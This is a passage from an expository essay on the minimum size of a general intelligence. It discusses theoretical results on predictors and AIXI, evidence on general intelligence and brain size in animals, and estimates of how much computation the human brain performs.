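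The limit is nearly exact, because Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than n is enough. For n = 1,000,000 bits (125 kilobytes), the extra complexity is about 40 bits plus a constant.

Legg extends the theorem to agents that learn from reward, since they have to predict which actions will be rewarded, but it sets no useful minimum on program length for general intelligence in a realistic world. It applies only to agents that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences that no physical process is likely to produce. In the same paper, Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. After n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next digit with the first one whose output matches the digits so far. The sequences it can't learn are,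 in Legg's words, "practically impossible to compute".

Like AIXItl, the short predictor is slow as a result. After 20 digits it needs about 4 trillion steps to predict the next one, and after 100 digits it needs more than 10^60.

Legg notes that the theorem still holds if complexity takes time or memory into account, because reversing a digit takes almost no computation. A fast predictor will therefore fail on some sequence that takes about as much time or memory to generate as its own guesses. This version is closer to real life, but whatever generates the sequence must still run a copy of the predictor and output the opposite of each guess. Weather and fruit trees don't do this, but an opponent in a game might if it could simulate the agent exactly. A larger predictor has the same kind of weakness against a larger opponent, so this form of the theorem doesn't give a size at which generality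 begins.

Legg's last result is that these very powerful predictors can't be found mathematically. Beyond a complexity he puts at around 1,000 bits, no proof can show that a particular predictor learns everything up to that complexity, even when it does. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

### What learning can supply

Legg's theorem is about a program before it has learned anything. Like Turing's child machine, a short program can learn the content it lacks if the data contains it. For example, a simple predictor of repeating patterns can learn a pattern of a million random digits after seeing it once. The program stays short because it stores the digits in memory.

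Hutter relies on this when he argues that AIXI needs no built-in knowledge, because a teacher can supply it in the first few observations. If an environment takes a million bits to describe and a manual provides all but 1,000 of them, the limit on AIXI's total error falls from about 693,000 to about 693. He adds that there is no sharp line between building knowledge in and teaching it.

But an agent may need some knowledge before it has had time to learn anything. Hutter's example is a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out and then never works again. He concludes that a robot in the real world can't start from scratch and needs some built-in abilities, which "may not be that rudimentary at all". Veness and colleagues face the same problem. They argue that their agent will eventually act almost optimally, but their argument covers only environments where no mistake is permanent.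 So in a dangerous world, a general agent would need a longer starting program than the theory of AIXI suggests. Neither Hutter nor Veness and colleagues estimate how much longer.

Learning also can't supply the information that Legg's hardest sequences require. His predictor for complexity n contains a count of how many programs of up to n bits go on producing output forever, and a learner can't work out that number however long it watches the sequence. Hutter worries that evolution may have put something similar into human genes, namely digits of a number called Ω, whose first n binary digits hold the answers to 2^n problems that no algorithm can solve. If human reasoning depended on such a number, intelligence could be irreducibly complicated, and no short program would achieve it in a reasonable time. This seems unlikely because, by his own account, the time it takes to compute Ω's digits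 grows faster than any computable function, so evolution would have had trouble finding more than a few.

### Storing answers or working them out

An agent that knows how to work out an answer can store the answer or calculate it again each time. Hutter mentions the digits of π, which a short program can produce slowly and a longer one quickly. In tic-tac-toe, for example, each of the nine squares can be empty or hold either player's mark, so there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 boards. A table with the best move for each would take about ten kilobytes, and choosing a move would take one look-up. A program without the table can be much shorter, but from an empty board it may have to examine up to 362,880 orders of play.

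A little knowledge can replace a great deal of computation. In AIXItl, each bit of a good program that the designer leaves out doubles the computation needed for the search, so supplying 20 correct bits reduces it by a factor of about a million. Similarly, once an agent has found the two prime factors needed to decode the coded messages, it can store them and decode every later message with little computation.

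A small AGI with little running compute could therefore make up for it with stored results, if somebody had done the calculation in advance by training it or designing it well. A system with little memory could calculate more instead, but a system short of both could do neither. Storage helps only with problems that come up again in a recognisable form, so a system that relies on it will do worst on unfamiliar tasks, which matter most for generality.

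### Putting the limit in the definition

AIXI leaves limited resources as an engineering problem to solve later, but Pei Wang thinks they are part of what intelligence is. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *A General Theory of Intelligence* uses the same definition because any real system's hardware has finite storage and speed. By this definition AIXI isn't intelligent, because it never runs short of resources, but a small machine that has to learn from experience with limited resources could be. A reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would be closer to how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts. That would make level of ability part of the definition again. Neither definition specifies how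 much memory or speed adaptation requires.

Russell and Subramanian define the best program for a particular machine. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) begins with the observation that a chess program can be perfectly rational in principle and still take 10^50 times too long to move. Their alternative is:

Best program = argmax V(l, M, E), over every program l that machine M can run

V is the program's expected score across a set of environments E, and a program that thinks for too long loses points. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them must be the best at tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify which.

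One of their simpler examples shows how compute can set a machine's level. Suppose a machine has three decision procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take two, five and seven seconds. If it has to decide within four seconds, it can use only the worst one. On a machine twice as fast, the best procedure takes three and a half seconds, so decision quality rises from 0.2 to 0.7.

In this example the faster machine runs a different procedure. This counts against the view that a cat-level AGI would be a human-level one with less compute, since the best program for a small machine might have a different design, and perhaps a narrower range. Russell and Subramanian also prove that some programs meet a weaker standard under any time pressure, which is more favorable to a single scalable method. But that standard is asymptotic, and asymptotic standards usually ignore constant factors,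 such as a thousandfold difference in hardware. The small-AGI question is about differences of that kind.

The definition gives every machine a best program, however small the machine is, but it includes no criterion for calling that program general. Russell and Subramanian mention Cherniak's (1986) proposal for "minimal rationality", which sets a lower limit on the reasoning powers of any rational agent. Deriving a minimum amount of hardware from that limit would take a further argument.

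Orseau and Ring combine the universal intelligence measure with Russell's approach. They define the best agent that can work within t steps per action and l bits of memory, where the memory has to hold both the program and everything the agent learns. For the question of small AGI, this is a better measure of size than Legg's, which counts only the program. They then make the agent part of its environment, which runs the agent's program and can alter or destroy it. The environment now determines how much computation the agent gets, so the definition drops the time limit and keeps only a limit on the agent's starting length.

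They illustrate this with a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a square of l cells containing a pattern called its heart, and its goal is to keep the heart intact when moving shapes arrive from outside. They write that the agent might have to learn about its surroundings and respond intelligently, "provided l is large enough", but they don't say how large. Limiting the agent's starting length doesn't keep it small either, because it can grow after the first step.

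Critics doubt that the framework could supply an answer. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that it provides no way to predict how the environment will behave, so it can't be a basis for building such agents. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that the framework seems to capture every problem that comes from being part of the world, but argues that it assumes too little to give a useful theory of intelligence. The paper also notes that a variant of AIXI that can reason about agents like itself still assumes unlimited computation.

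### Which worlds, and how fast

A useful minimum size would require some assumption about the world. Legg saw that it doesn't help to limit the computation of only the environment or only the agent. If the environment must be quick to compute but the agent can take any amount of time, his short predictor learns every such environment. If only the agent is limited, it fails for reasons that have little to do with real life. He suggested limiting both and asking how quickly the agent learns, but warned that this would make the analysis much harder.

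A counting argument gives one such limit. An agent with b bits of memory can be in at most 2^b states, so it can't distinguish more than 2^b pasts. To learn every repeating pattern of 100 binary digits, of which there are 2^100, it needs at least 100 bits, and for patterns of 200 digits it needs at least 200. The requirement rises steadily with the task, with no memory size below which an agent learns nothing and above which it learns everything. A sharp minimum could exist only if the tasks of ordinary life all needed some large body of knowledge in common, such as the model of the world that Ruthenis thinks a general mind must have. The size of that body of knowledge depends on facts about the world, which these theorems don't contain.

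## What do animal brains show about size and ability?

Animals are the closest thing we have to an experiment on the facts the theorems leave out. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a human about 86 billion, and both have to find food, remember places and avoid danger. If animals and humans are general intelligences of different levels, as the small-AGI view suggests, an animal that is good at one kind of task should tend to be good at others, and animals with bigger brains should do better at nearly everything.

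### Looking for a general factor

People who do well on one sort of mental test usually do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a general factor called g, and biologists have looked for the same factor in animals. They extract it in three steps:

1. They give many individuals several different tasks.
2. For each pair of tasks, they calculate the correlation, which is 0 if success at one is unrelated to success at the other and 1 if the two go together perfectly.
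3. They find the weighted sum of task scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between individuals. An individual's weighted sum is its score on g.

If there are k tasks and every pair has the same correlation r, the factor's share of the total variation is:

Share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Ten tests with correlations of about 0.33 give a share of 40%. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), a review of the evidence in animals, reports that 40% is usual for humans.

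The review reports shares of mostly 30% to 40% for mice. The standard mouse test has five tasks, including telling odours apart and navigating a maze. Mice with a high g also search a complicated maze more efficiently and are better at working out by elimination what an unfamiliar item means. Training a mouse's working memory raises its g. Boldness doesn't seem to explain g, since drugs that reduce anxiety made mice explore more without improving their scores.

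These shares make the evidence look stronger than it is. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals* (2020), Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues collected 555 correlations between pairs of animal abilities. The average was only 0.185, which they consider relatively weak support for general intelligence. With five tasks, an average correlation of 0.185 means the factor accounts for 35% of the variation, close to the human figure. But it would account for 20% even if the five tasks were unrelated, because it can always account for at least one task's worth of variation.

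Results for chimpanzees conflict. In one study that Burkart and colleagues review, 99 chimpanzees took 13 tests, and the researchers found a general factor and estimated that genes accounted for 53% of the variation in it. The results held when 86 of the animals took the tests again two years later. In an earlier study, 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children took a similar set of tests, and the researchers found no general factor in either species. Since a general factor appears in nearly every large study of humans, its absence in the children suggests that the tests could miss it.

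More recent papers report a general factor in pigeons (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024, *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*) and in dogs (*Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*). The dog paper warns that the factor is "only a statistical construct" until other evidence shows what it measures.

Even a strong g would not show that an animal is general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that g describes a population, not the generality of any one agent. If a hundred identical pocket calculators had batteries in different condition, the ones with weak batteries would do badly at addition, multiplication and square roots. The analysis would then find a strong general factor, although a calculator can only do arithmetic. But if every crow were equally clever, the analysis would find no g in crows, however wide their range of abilities.

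Several commentaries on the review make related objections. Arden and Zietsch (2017) state theirs in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction and argue that we can't infer from it what kind of mental process produced the scores. The general factor, g, could come from general health, from separate abilities that help one another to develop, or from different tasks drawing on some of the same abilities, such as working memory. A mind with many separate abilities could therefore produce a g as easily as a mind that uses one general method.

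Burkart and colleagues agree that a statistical factor, g, isn't enough and suggest a test. If g reflects only health, it should raise performance on inborn routines as much as on learned skills, whereas if it reflects flexible intelligence, inborn routines should correlate with one another less than learned skills do. Nobody has yet settled the question this way.

### Do some species do better at everything?

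The small-AGI view depends more on differences between species than on differences within them. The evidence for a general factor is also better across species than within them. Burkart and colleagues call the cross-species factor capital G. Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled experiments on 24 groups of primates, mostly genera, using nine kinds of task, including detours, tool use and learning that a previously correct choice has become wrong. A single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings. According to Discover, very few genera did well on one task and particularly badly on another, and great apes were near the top and lemurs at the bottom.

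Another group of researchers used reports of primates' natural behaviour, such as inventing new behaviour, using tools and deceiving one another. One factor accounted for 65% of the variation between species, and it correlated with Deaner's factor from the laboratory. That agreement is encouraging because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. It also suggests that the reports are not only noise, although some commentators object to counting them.

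The general factor tends to disappear when researchers give the same tests to individuals of several species and analyse the results together. In *A Modular Mind*, Amici and colleagues (2012) tested 99 apes and monkeys of seven species on 17 tasks and found no general factor. Most of the variation depended on the species and the kind of task. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are noisy and that closely matched species differ mainly in their specialities. Chimpanzees and orangutans, for example, are more inclined than gorillas to get at hidden food.

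In a commentary, Woodley of Menie and colleagues offer another explanation, that tests nearly every child passes hide the real difference between children and chimpanzees. They removed the tests on which children varied least, one at a time. As they did, the size of the children's advantage on each remaining test more closely matched how strongly that test depended on g, and the match was nearly perfect once only three tests were left. Burkart and colleagues say this solves the problem, but that seems too strong, because three points often fall close to a straight line by chance.

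So primates that are far apart, such as lemurs and chimpanzees, probably differ in something general. It is much less clear whether gorillas and orangutans do. Even the broad ranking covers only tasks that suit an animal with hands and good eyesight, so it can't be extended to bees.

### Brain size and body size

The fictional history of AGI from 2021 treats the ratio of brain size to body size as determining how much intelligence an animal has to spare. The reasoning behind such ratios is that running a body takes up some of the brain, and only the rest is available for anything else.

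The simple ratio gives strange results. BuzzFeed News' *Does (Brain) Size Matter?* (2015) gives the marmoset, a small monkey with no great reputation for intelligence, a brain that is 2.7% of its body mass, compared with 2% in humans. In the 1970s, Harry Jerison proposed a more forgiving measure, the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the brain expected of a typical mammal of its size. With masses in grams, the usual formula is:

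EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

A 65-kilogram person with a 1,400-gram brain has an encephalization quotient (EQ) of about 7. A 350-gram marmoset has an EQ of about 1.6, even though its brain is 2.7% of its body weight, compared with about 2.2% for the person. EQ correctly ranks the person above the marmoset, but it also ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, and gorillas rank higher in Deaner's comparison of cognitive ability.

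In 2007, Deaner and colleagues tested which of eight measures of brain size best predicted their ranking. According to Grand Valley State University, they were surprised to find that the best predictors were the overall size of the brain and of the neocortex, the folded outer layer that makes up most of a primate's brain. But the relationship is loose. Spider monkeys rank above gorillas, whose brains are more than four times as big.

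MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, tested 567 animals of 36 species, mostly mammals and birds, on two problems. In one, the animal repeatedly found food in one container, then watched a person move it to another and had to search in the new place. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the side. Absolute brain volume predicted success better than brain volume adjusted for body size did. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but species that lived in larger groups did not. The tests were designed to measure self-control, which is only a small part of general intelligence.

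*Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* reports that total brain size also predicted memory performance across 41 primate species, while EQ did not. The size of the brain regions thought to handle short-term memory was no better a predictor than total brain size. But across 46 primate species and eight tests of mental control, the size of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, predicted performance better than total brain size did.

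Body size still has some effect. Deaner, quoted in *Bigger is smarter* (2007), says completely controlling for body size is "almost certainly a mistake" but thinks a partial correction is probably needed. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why elephants and whales don't outthink people, or why men and women show no consistent difference in IQ even though men have larger brains.

*A farewell to EQ* estimates how large the correction should be by comparing males and females of primate species in which one sex is much bigger. If the sexes are about equally clever, the difference in their brain sizes shows how much extra brain a bigger body needs. Brain mass rises with about the 0.27th power of body mass, so an animal with twice the body mass needs 21% more brain to be equally clever. The figure is 59% under EQ and 100% under the simple ratio. The 2021 story therefore corrects for body size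 far too heavily, at least for primates.

Even with the smaller correction for body size, an elephant's brain comes out about as large as a human's. A five-tonne elephant weighs about 77 times as much as a 65-kilogram person, and 77^0.27 is about 3.2. Dividing the elephant's 4.6-kilogram brain by 3.2 gives about 1.4 kilograms, the size of a human brain. Either elephants are as clever as people in ways that nobody has managed to test, or brain mass is the wrong measure for comparing an elephant with a primate.

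### Counting neurons

Brains of the same mass can contain very different numbers of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in small samples. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) used this method on 28 bird species in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*. The table gives rounded figures from studies of this kind, except for the honeybee, whose neurons other researchers counted, and the chimpanzee, whose total is an estimate from other primates. The last column gives the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex or, for the raven, in the pallium, which has similar functions in birds.

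| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 1 milligram | 1 million | none |
| Mouse | 0.4 grams | 71 million | 14 million |
| Cat | 30 grams | 1.2 billion | 250 million |
| Raven | 14 grams | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 400 grams | 28 billion | 6 billion |
| Elephant | 4.6 kilograms | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kilograms | 86 billion | 16 billion |

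The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but about 98% of them are in its cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. Most neurons there are tiny and have only a handful of synapses each. The elephant's cortex has about a third as many neurons as a human's, so the elephant probably has fewer synapses in total. A well-known online argument that brains and AI systems follow the same scaling trend uses the correct threefold ratio, but its figure of 2.6 billion elephant neurons is too low by a factor of 100.

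Ranking by number of cortical neurons puts most of these animals in a believable order. It also puts the cat well below the raven, which complicates the 2021 story's claim that nothing much below the scale of a cat can be truly general. A raven's brain has half the mass of a cat's but nearly twice as many neurons. If ravens are general and cats are not, the story's limit would be wrong as a limit on brain mass but could still be roughly right as a limit on neuron count.

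The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, is an exception to the ranking of ability by neuron count. It has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number, but nobody has shown that it is cleverer than a person.

### The raven and the bumblebee

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested whether ravens could prepare for something that wasn't in front of them. The birds first learned that a certain tool opened a box containing food. The experimenters then took the box away, later offered the birds a tray of objects that included the tool, and brought the box back after a further delay. In another version, the useful object was a token that a person would exchange for food. The ravens usually took the right object, even when they had to wait 17 hours to use it, and sometimes passed up a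 small immediate treat to get it.

Ravens plan ahead when they hide food, which could be a narrow inborn skill. But in an experiment, they also planned for using tools and trading with people, which they don't normally do. This suggests that their planning isn't tied to food-hiding. The researchers concluded that the ravens performed about as well as apes had in similar experiments. A chimpanzee's brain has nearly 30 times the mass of a raven's, and its cortex has about five times as many neurons as a raven's pallium.

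But the ravens may not have been planning. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated a learner that gives an object a higher value whenever a reward follows it. The simulated learner chose the tool about as often as the ravens did, without representing the future. If Lind is right, the raven experiment is weaker evidence that ravens reason like people. The simulation also shows that a very simple learning method can produce behavior that looks like planning, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a small general system.

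The bumblebee is a harder case because its brain has about two thousand times fewer neurons than the raven's. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, Loukola and colleagues (2017) taught bees to move a small ball to a marked spot in return for sugar water. Other bees watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls, the only one not fixed in place. When the observers had their turn with all three balls free, they usually moved the nearest one, even if it was a different colour. They had learned what to do with a ball by watching, and found an easier way to do it than the one they saw.

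In the wild, bumblebees do nothing like moving balls, so they are unlikely to have an inborn routine for it. But watching another bee may only have drawn their attention to the balls and the marked spot, and they could then have learned the task by trial and error. Insects can also be inflexible. Burkart and colleagues describe digging wasps that measure a hole before placing a larva in it with its prey. A wasp interrupted at any point has to start the whole sequence again.

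Whether the bee shows how small a general intelligence can be depends on how wide a range of tasks counts as general. If the ball experiment is enough, general intelligence needs no more than about a million neurons, and the brain of the cat in the 2021 story is a thousand times bigger than necessary. If a general mind must also be able to learn a game from a description, as Ruthenis requires, neither the bee nor the raven has been shown to qualify. Each experiment tested one species on one new task. A bee that learned dozens of unrelated tasks would be much stronger evidence. The best test of whether its small brain limits its range would be to check whether learning later tasks made it forget earlier ones.

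### Why are humans so different?

Herculano-Houzel (2012) argues in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain* that humans have about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain the size of theirs. Rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. Primates are unusual in that their neurons stay much the same size as brains get larger, so a primate brain with ten times as many neurons has only about ten times the mass.

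On her account, humans have about the brain size expected of a primate with their body size, and the great apes are the exceptions, since gorillas and orangutans have unusually big bodies for their brains. The human ratio of brain to body size looks special largely because people compare humans with these apes.

Those who think scale explains human intelligence add two arguments. The first is that every major part of the human brain exists in other mammals and seems to do a similar job there. The second is that a new part had little time to evolve, since the human line split from the chimpanzee's only about six or seven million years ago and most of the growth in the brain came later. Adjusting how long a brain grows or how large its parts become takes much less genetic change than evolving a new part.

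Humans have three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which hardly seems enough to explain science and cities. The scaling view attributes the rest to language and culture. Animals learn mainly from their own experience, while people can also learn what millions of others have worked out. Once early humans could pass on techniques accurately enough, each useful technique made a larger brain and a longer childhood more worthwhile, which allowed people to learn still more. This resembles the chain reaction in Turing's atomic pile, but it runs through a population instead of a single mind.

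The comparison of chimpanzees with young children supports the part about culture. Two-year-olds did no better than chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and cause and effect, but they did better on social problems, such as learning from a demonstration or understanding what someone was pointing at. We would expect this if the human advantage begins with learning from other people. But two-year-olds have years of development ahead of them, and some of the chimpanzees were adults, so equal scores don't show that the two species have equal ability to reason about objects.

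Some commentators on the review by Burkart and colleagues argue that brain size can't matter much, because Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans but were less capable. Burkart and colleagues reply that modern humans lived in much larger groups, and so had more people to learn from. If so, the same brain can reach very different levels of ability depending on what its owner has the chance to learn.

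Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), by contrast, argue in *Darwin's mistake* that other animals notice similarities between things they perceive but can't reason about abstract relations as people can. A person can see that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account, although a key looks nothing like a password. On this view, human brains have a system for handling such relations that other animals lack, and no amount of extra cortex would produce it in a chimpanzee. Robin Hanson said that this kind of difference in architecture would change his mind about whether intelligence has a simple essence.

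Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised by people from infancy have learned some signs but nothing like a full language. The human brain must differ in some way that lets people learn from culture. The difference could be the extra neurons, or a fairly small change in how existing regions connect, which anatomists might overlook. So the failure to find a new part is better evidence against a large new structure than against a small new mechanism.

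The pilot whale is also hard to explain on the scaling view. Supporters of that view answer that pilot whales grow up faster than people, live in open water with little to make tools from, and can sustain a large brain because it needs little energy compared with their enormous bodies. Each explanation is plausible, but together they mean that the number of neurons predicts ability only after adjusting for childhood, surroundings and the brain's energy use, and a theory with that many adjustments can fit almost any animal.

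On balance, more neurons, together with language and culture, explain more of the evidence than an entirely new kind of brain does. If so, the step from ape to human was mostly a change of level, and apes already had most of what makes a mind general. If Penn and colleagues are right, humans gained a generality that apes lack at any brain size, and anyone defending the small-AGI view would have to explain how large a brain that generality needs.

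### What evolution proves about size

A working brain is large enough for what it does, but it may be larger than necessary, since a better design might do the same with less. There is some reason to think a better design than the human brain is possible. Human reasoning appeared recently, so evolution has had little time to make abstract reasoning efficient, and it may have produced human reasoning mainly by enlarging an ape's brain. Evolution can only modify existing brains, and each change has to help the animals that carry it. Much of the human brain also controls the body, which a reasoning machine may not need to do.

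Olkowicz and colleagues found that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Every extra gram makes flying harder, which may be why birds evolved more densely packed neurons than mammals did. The finding shows that primate brains are bigger than they need to be for the number of neurons they hold. It doesn't show that the same abilities need fewer neurons, although the ravens' performance suggests that they might.

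Evolution's lack of foresight may be less of a handicap than it seems, though. Human reasoning may be recent, but it relies on learning abilities that are hundreds of millions of years old, and animals that learned efficiently had an advantage throughout that time. Engineers have been designing neural networks for less than a century. They can use methods unavailable to a brain, such as training one system on many computers at once and then copying the result, but it isn't obvious that this makes up for evolution's head start. A chimpanzee's brain has much the same design as a human's but is apparently too small or too different to support human reasoning, so a smaller machine would need a better design than evolution's.

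This also answers the reader of the 2021 story who doubted that evolution had found nearly the most efficient design. If brains grew gradually and humans were the first animals to pass some threshold, they would be only just above it however efficient the design was. A wasteful design would have a higher threshold, so the first species to cross it would have needed a bigger brain. Human brains could therefore be near the minimum size for evolution's design but far above the minimum for the best possible one.

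Even a human-sized brain is enough only under certain conditions. To do mathematics, a newborn's brain needs the learning abilities its genes supply, years of experience and a society that already knows some mathematics. A machine with the same capacity but a worse learning method or a worse education might fall well short of a person. Evidence from small brains has the same limitation, but it is still more useful for finding a minimum size than evidence from unintelligent large animals. One convincing case of general intelligence in a bee would rule out every minimum above the size of a bee's brain. No number of unintelligent large animals could establish a minimum, because their brains might be badly designed.

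## How much computation does a brain do, from insect to human?

Comparing a brain with a computer requires an estimate of the brain's operations per second, which no instrument measures. Researchers have estimated this rate by working out how much computation a program needs to copy a small part of a brain, by counting the signals that pass between neurons, and by adding up the operations an animal performs while it grows up. Their figures for the human brain differ by many orders of magnitude. The gap between a cat and a human, which matters more for the small-AGI view, can come out as 50-fold or 5,000-fold.

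### From the retina to the brain

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it well, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasons like this:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
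2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small beside the other uncertainties.

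100 million MIPS divided among 100 billion neurons is 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec doubts that this is enough to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for an efficient program that does the job of a thousand neurons at once. At this rate, a housefly with 100,000 neurons needs 100 MIPS, about enough for Navlab, an experimental self-driving vehicle, to follow a road. A honeybee would need 1,000 MIPS and a cat about 1.2 million.

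The figures for small animals are less reliable than the figure for humans, because Moravec scales up from the retina by volume and then down to the fly by number of neurons. The retina has about 100 million neurons, so its 1,000 MIPS works out to ten instructions per second per neuron. At that rate, a housefly would need one MIPS instead of Moravec's 100.

Moravec checks his estimate for the human brain against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer when it beat Garry Kasparov. That is a thirtieth of his estimate, and he finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But a third or a thousandth is also plausible, and either would fit a different estimate.

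He also estimates that the brain stores 100 million megabytes, assuming each of its 100 trillion synapses holds one byte. That is one megabyte for each MIPS, about the same ratio as in computers of the time. If the ratio is similar across animals, those with little computing power also have little memory, so we can't tell by comparing animals which of the two limits them.

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned whether a lack of computing speed was holding AI back. Moravec's examples of progress that kept pace with hardware came from areas such as chess and speech recognition, which many researchers had avoided because they thought processing power was the limit there. A faster computer might not help in areas where a program mainly needs knowledge. Moravec answered that intuition needs both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated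 knowledge.

In the same commentary, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina, a thin and highly specialised sheet, could represent the rest of the brain. He also preferred to scale by number of neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. He wrote that Moravec's estimate might therefore be 10 to 100 times too small, but a smaller ratio would mean the estimate was too large. Moravec defended scaling by volume by arguing that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one large one, so it should get the most computation out of a given volume, however many cells that takes.

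Sandberg then estimated the brain's computation from the cortex instead of the retina. He assumed that the cortex has about 10^14 links between small groups of neurons, each carrying 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that is 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. The rate of 100 signals a second now looks far too high. At one signal a second, Sandberg's method gives 10^14 instructions per second, the same as Moravec's figure.

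### Counting signals

In 2020, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a much fuller investigation, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, by Joseph Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy and consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares the brain to an old bridge. Counting the bridge's bricks gives a number that is enough to build a bridge, though a builder might need fewer.

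The method Carlsmith trusts most follows the brain's own signalling. A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, called a spike, along its branches to its synapses. His calculation is:

- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
- A neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second.
- Working out the effect of one spike at one synapse takes 1 to 100 FLOP.
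- The total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The same range allows each neuron between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s for computing whether to fire. Carlsmith thinks the range probably covers learning too, since many of the changes involved are slow. He expects the brain's other ways of signalling, such as chemicals that drift between cells, to add little to the total because they are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes, though some may still be important to what the brain does.

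His other methods give these figures for the whole brain:

| Method | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Moravec's retina figure, scaled up in several ways | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Neural networks that imitate the retina, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| An image classifier compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication between neurons, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| The brain's energy supply | at most about 7 × 10^21 |

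The estimates in the first two rows both start from the retina but barely agree. Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Networks that predict its output more fully need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. These networks may use more computation than necessary, since nobody designed them to minimize it. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the ratio between them ranges from 1,000 to 1,000,000 depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use.

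The comparison with the visual cortex uses a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, using 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the program needs 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate. To estimate the whole brain's computation from this, Carlsmith has to guess how much of the visual cortex does this task and how much more computation the program would need to do it as well as a person, and he calls these guesses "very made-up".

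The energy limit comes from the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so a perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The brain may not work by anything like ordinary arithmetic, so a computer might need more than this to match it, though Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely.

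Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. His central figure is ten times Moravec's.

The strongest argument for a much larger number concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Real dendrites can process some of the inputs before they reach the cell body. In Carlsmith's example with 1,000 inputs, a simple neuron takes 1,010 FLOP to process them once, and a neuron with ten dendrites that each do some processing takes only slightly more, 1,120. But one research group needed a seven-layer neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of a single neuron. That network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so 100 billion of them would need 2 × 10^21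 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this result. A smaller network might do as well, and the computation needed to predict a system can greatly exceed the useful computation the system performs. For example, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't be used to do a supercomputer's work.

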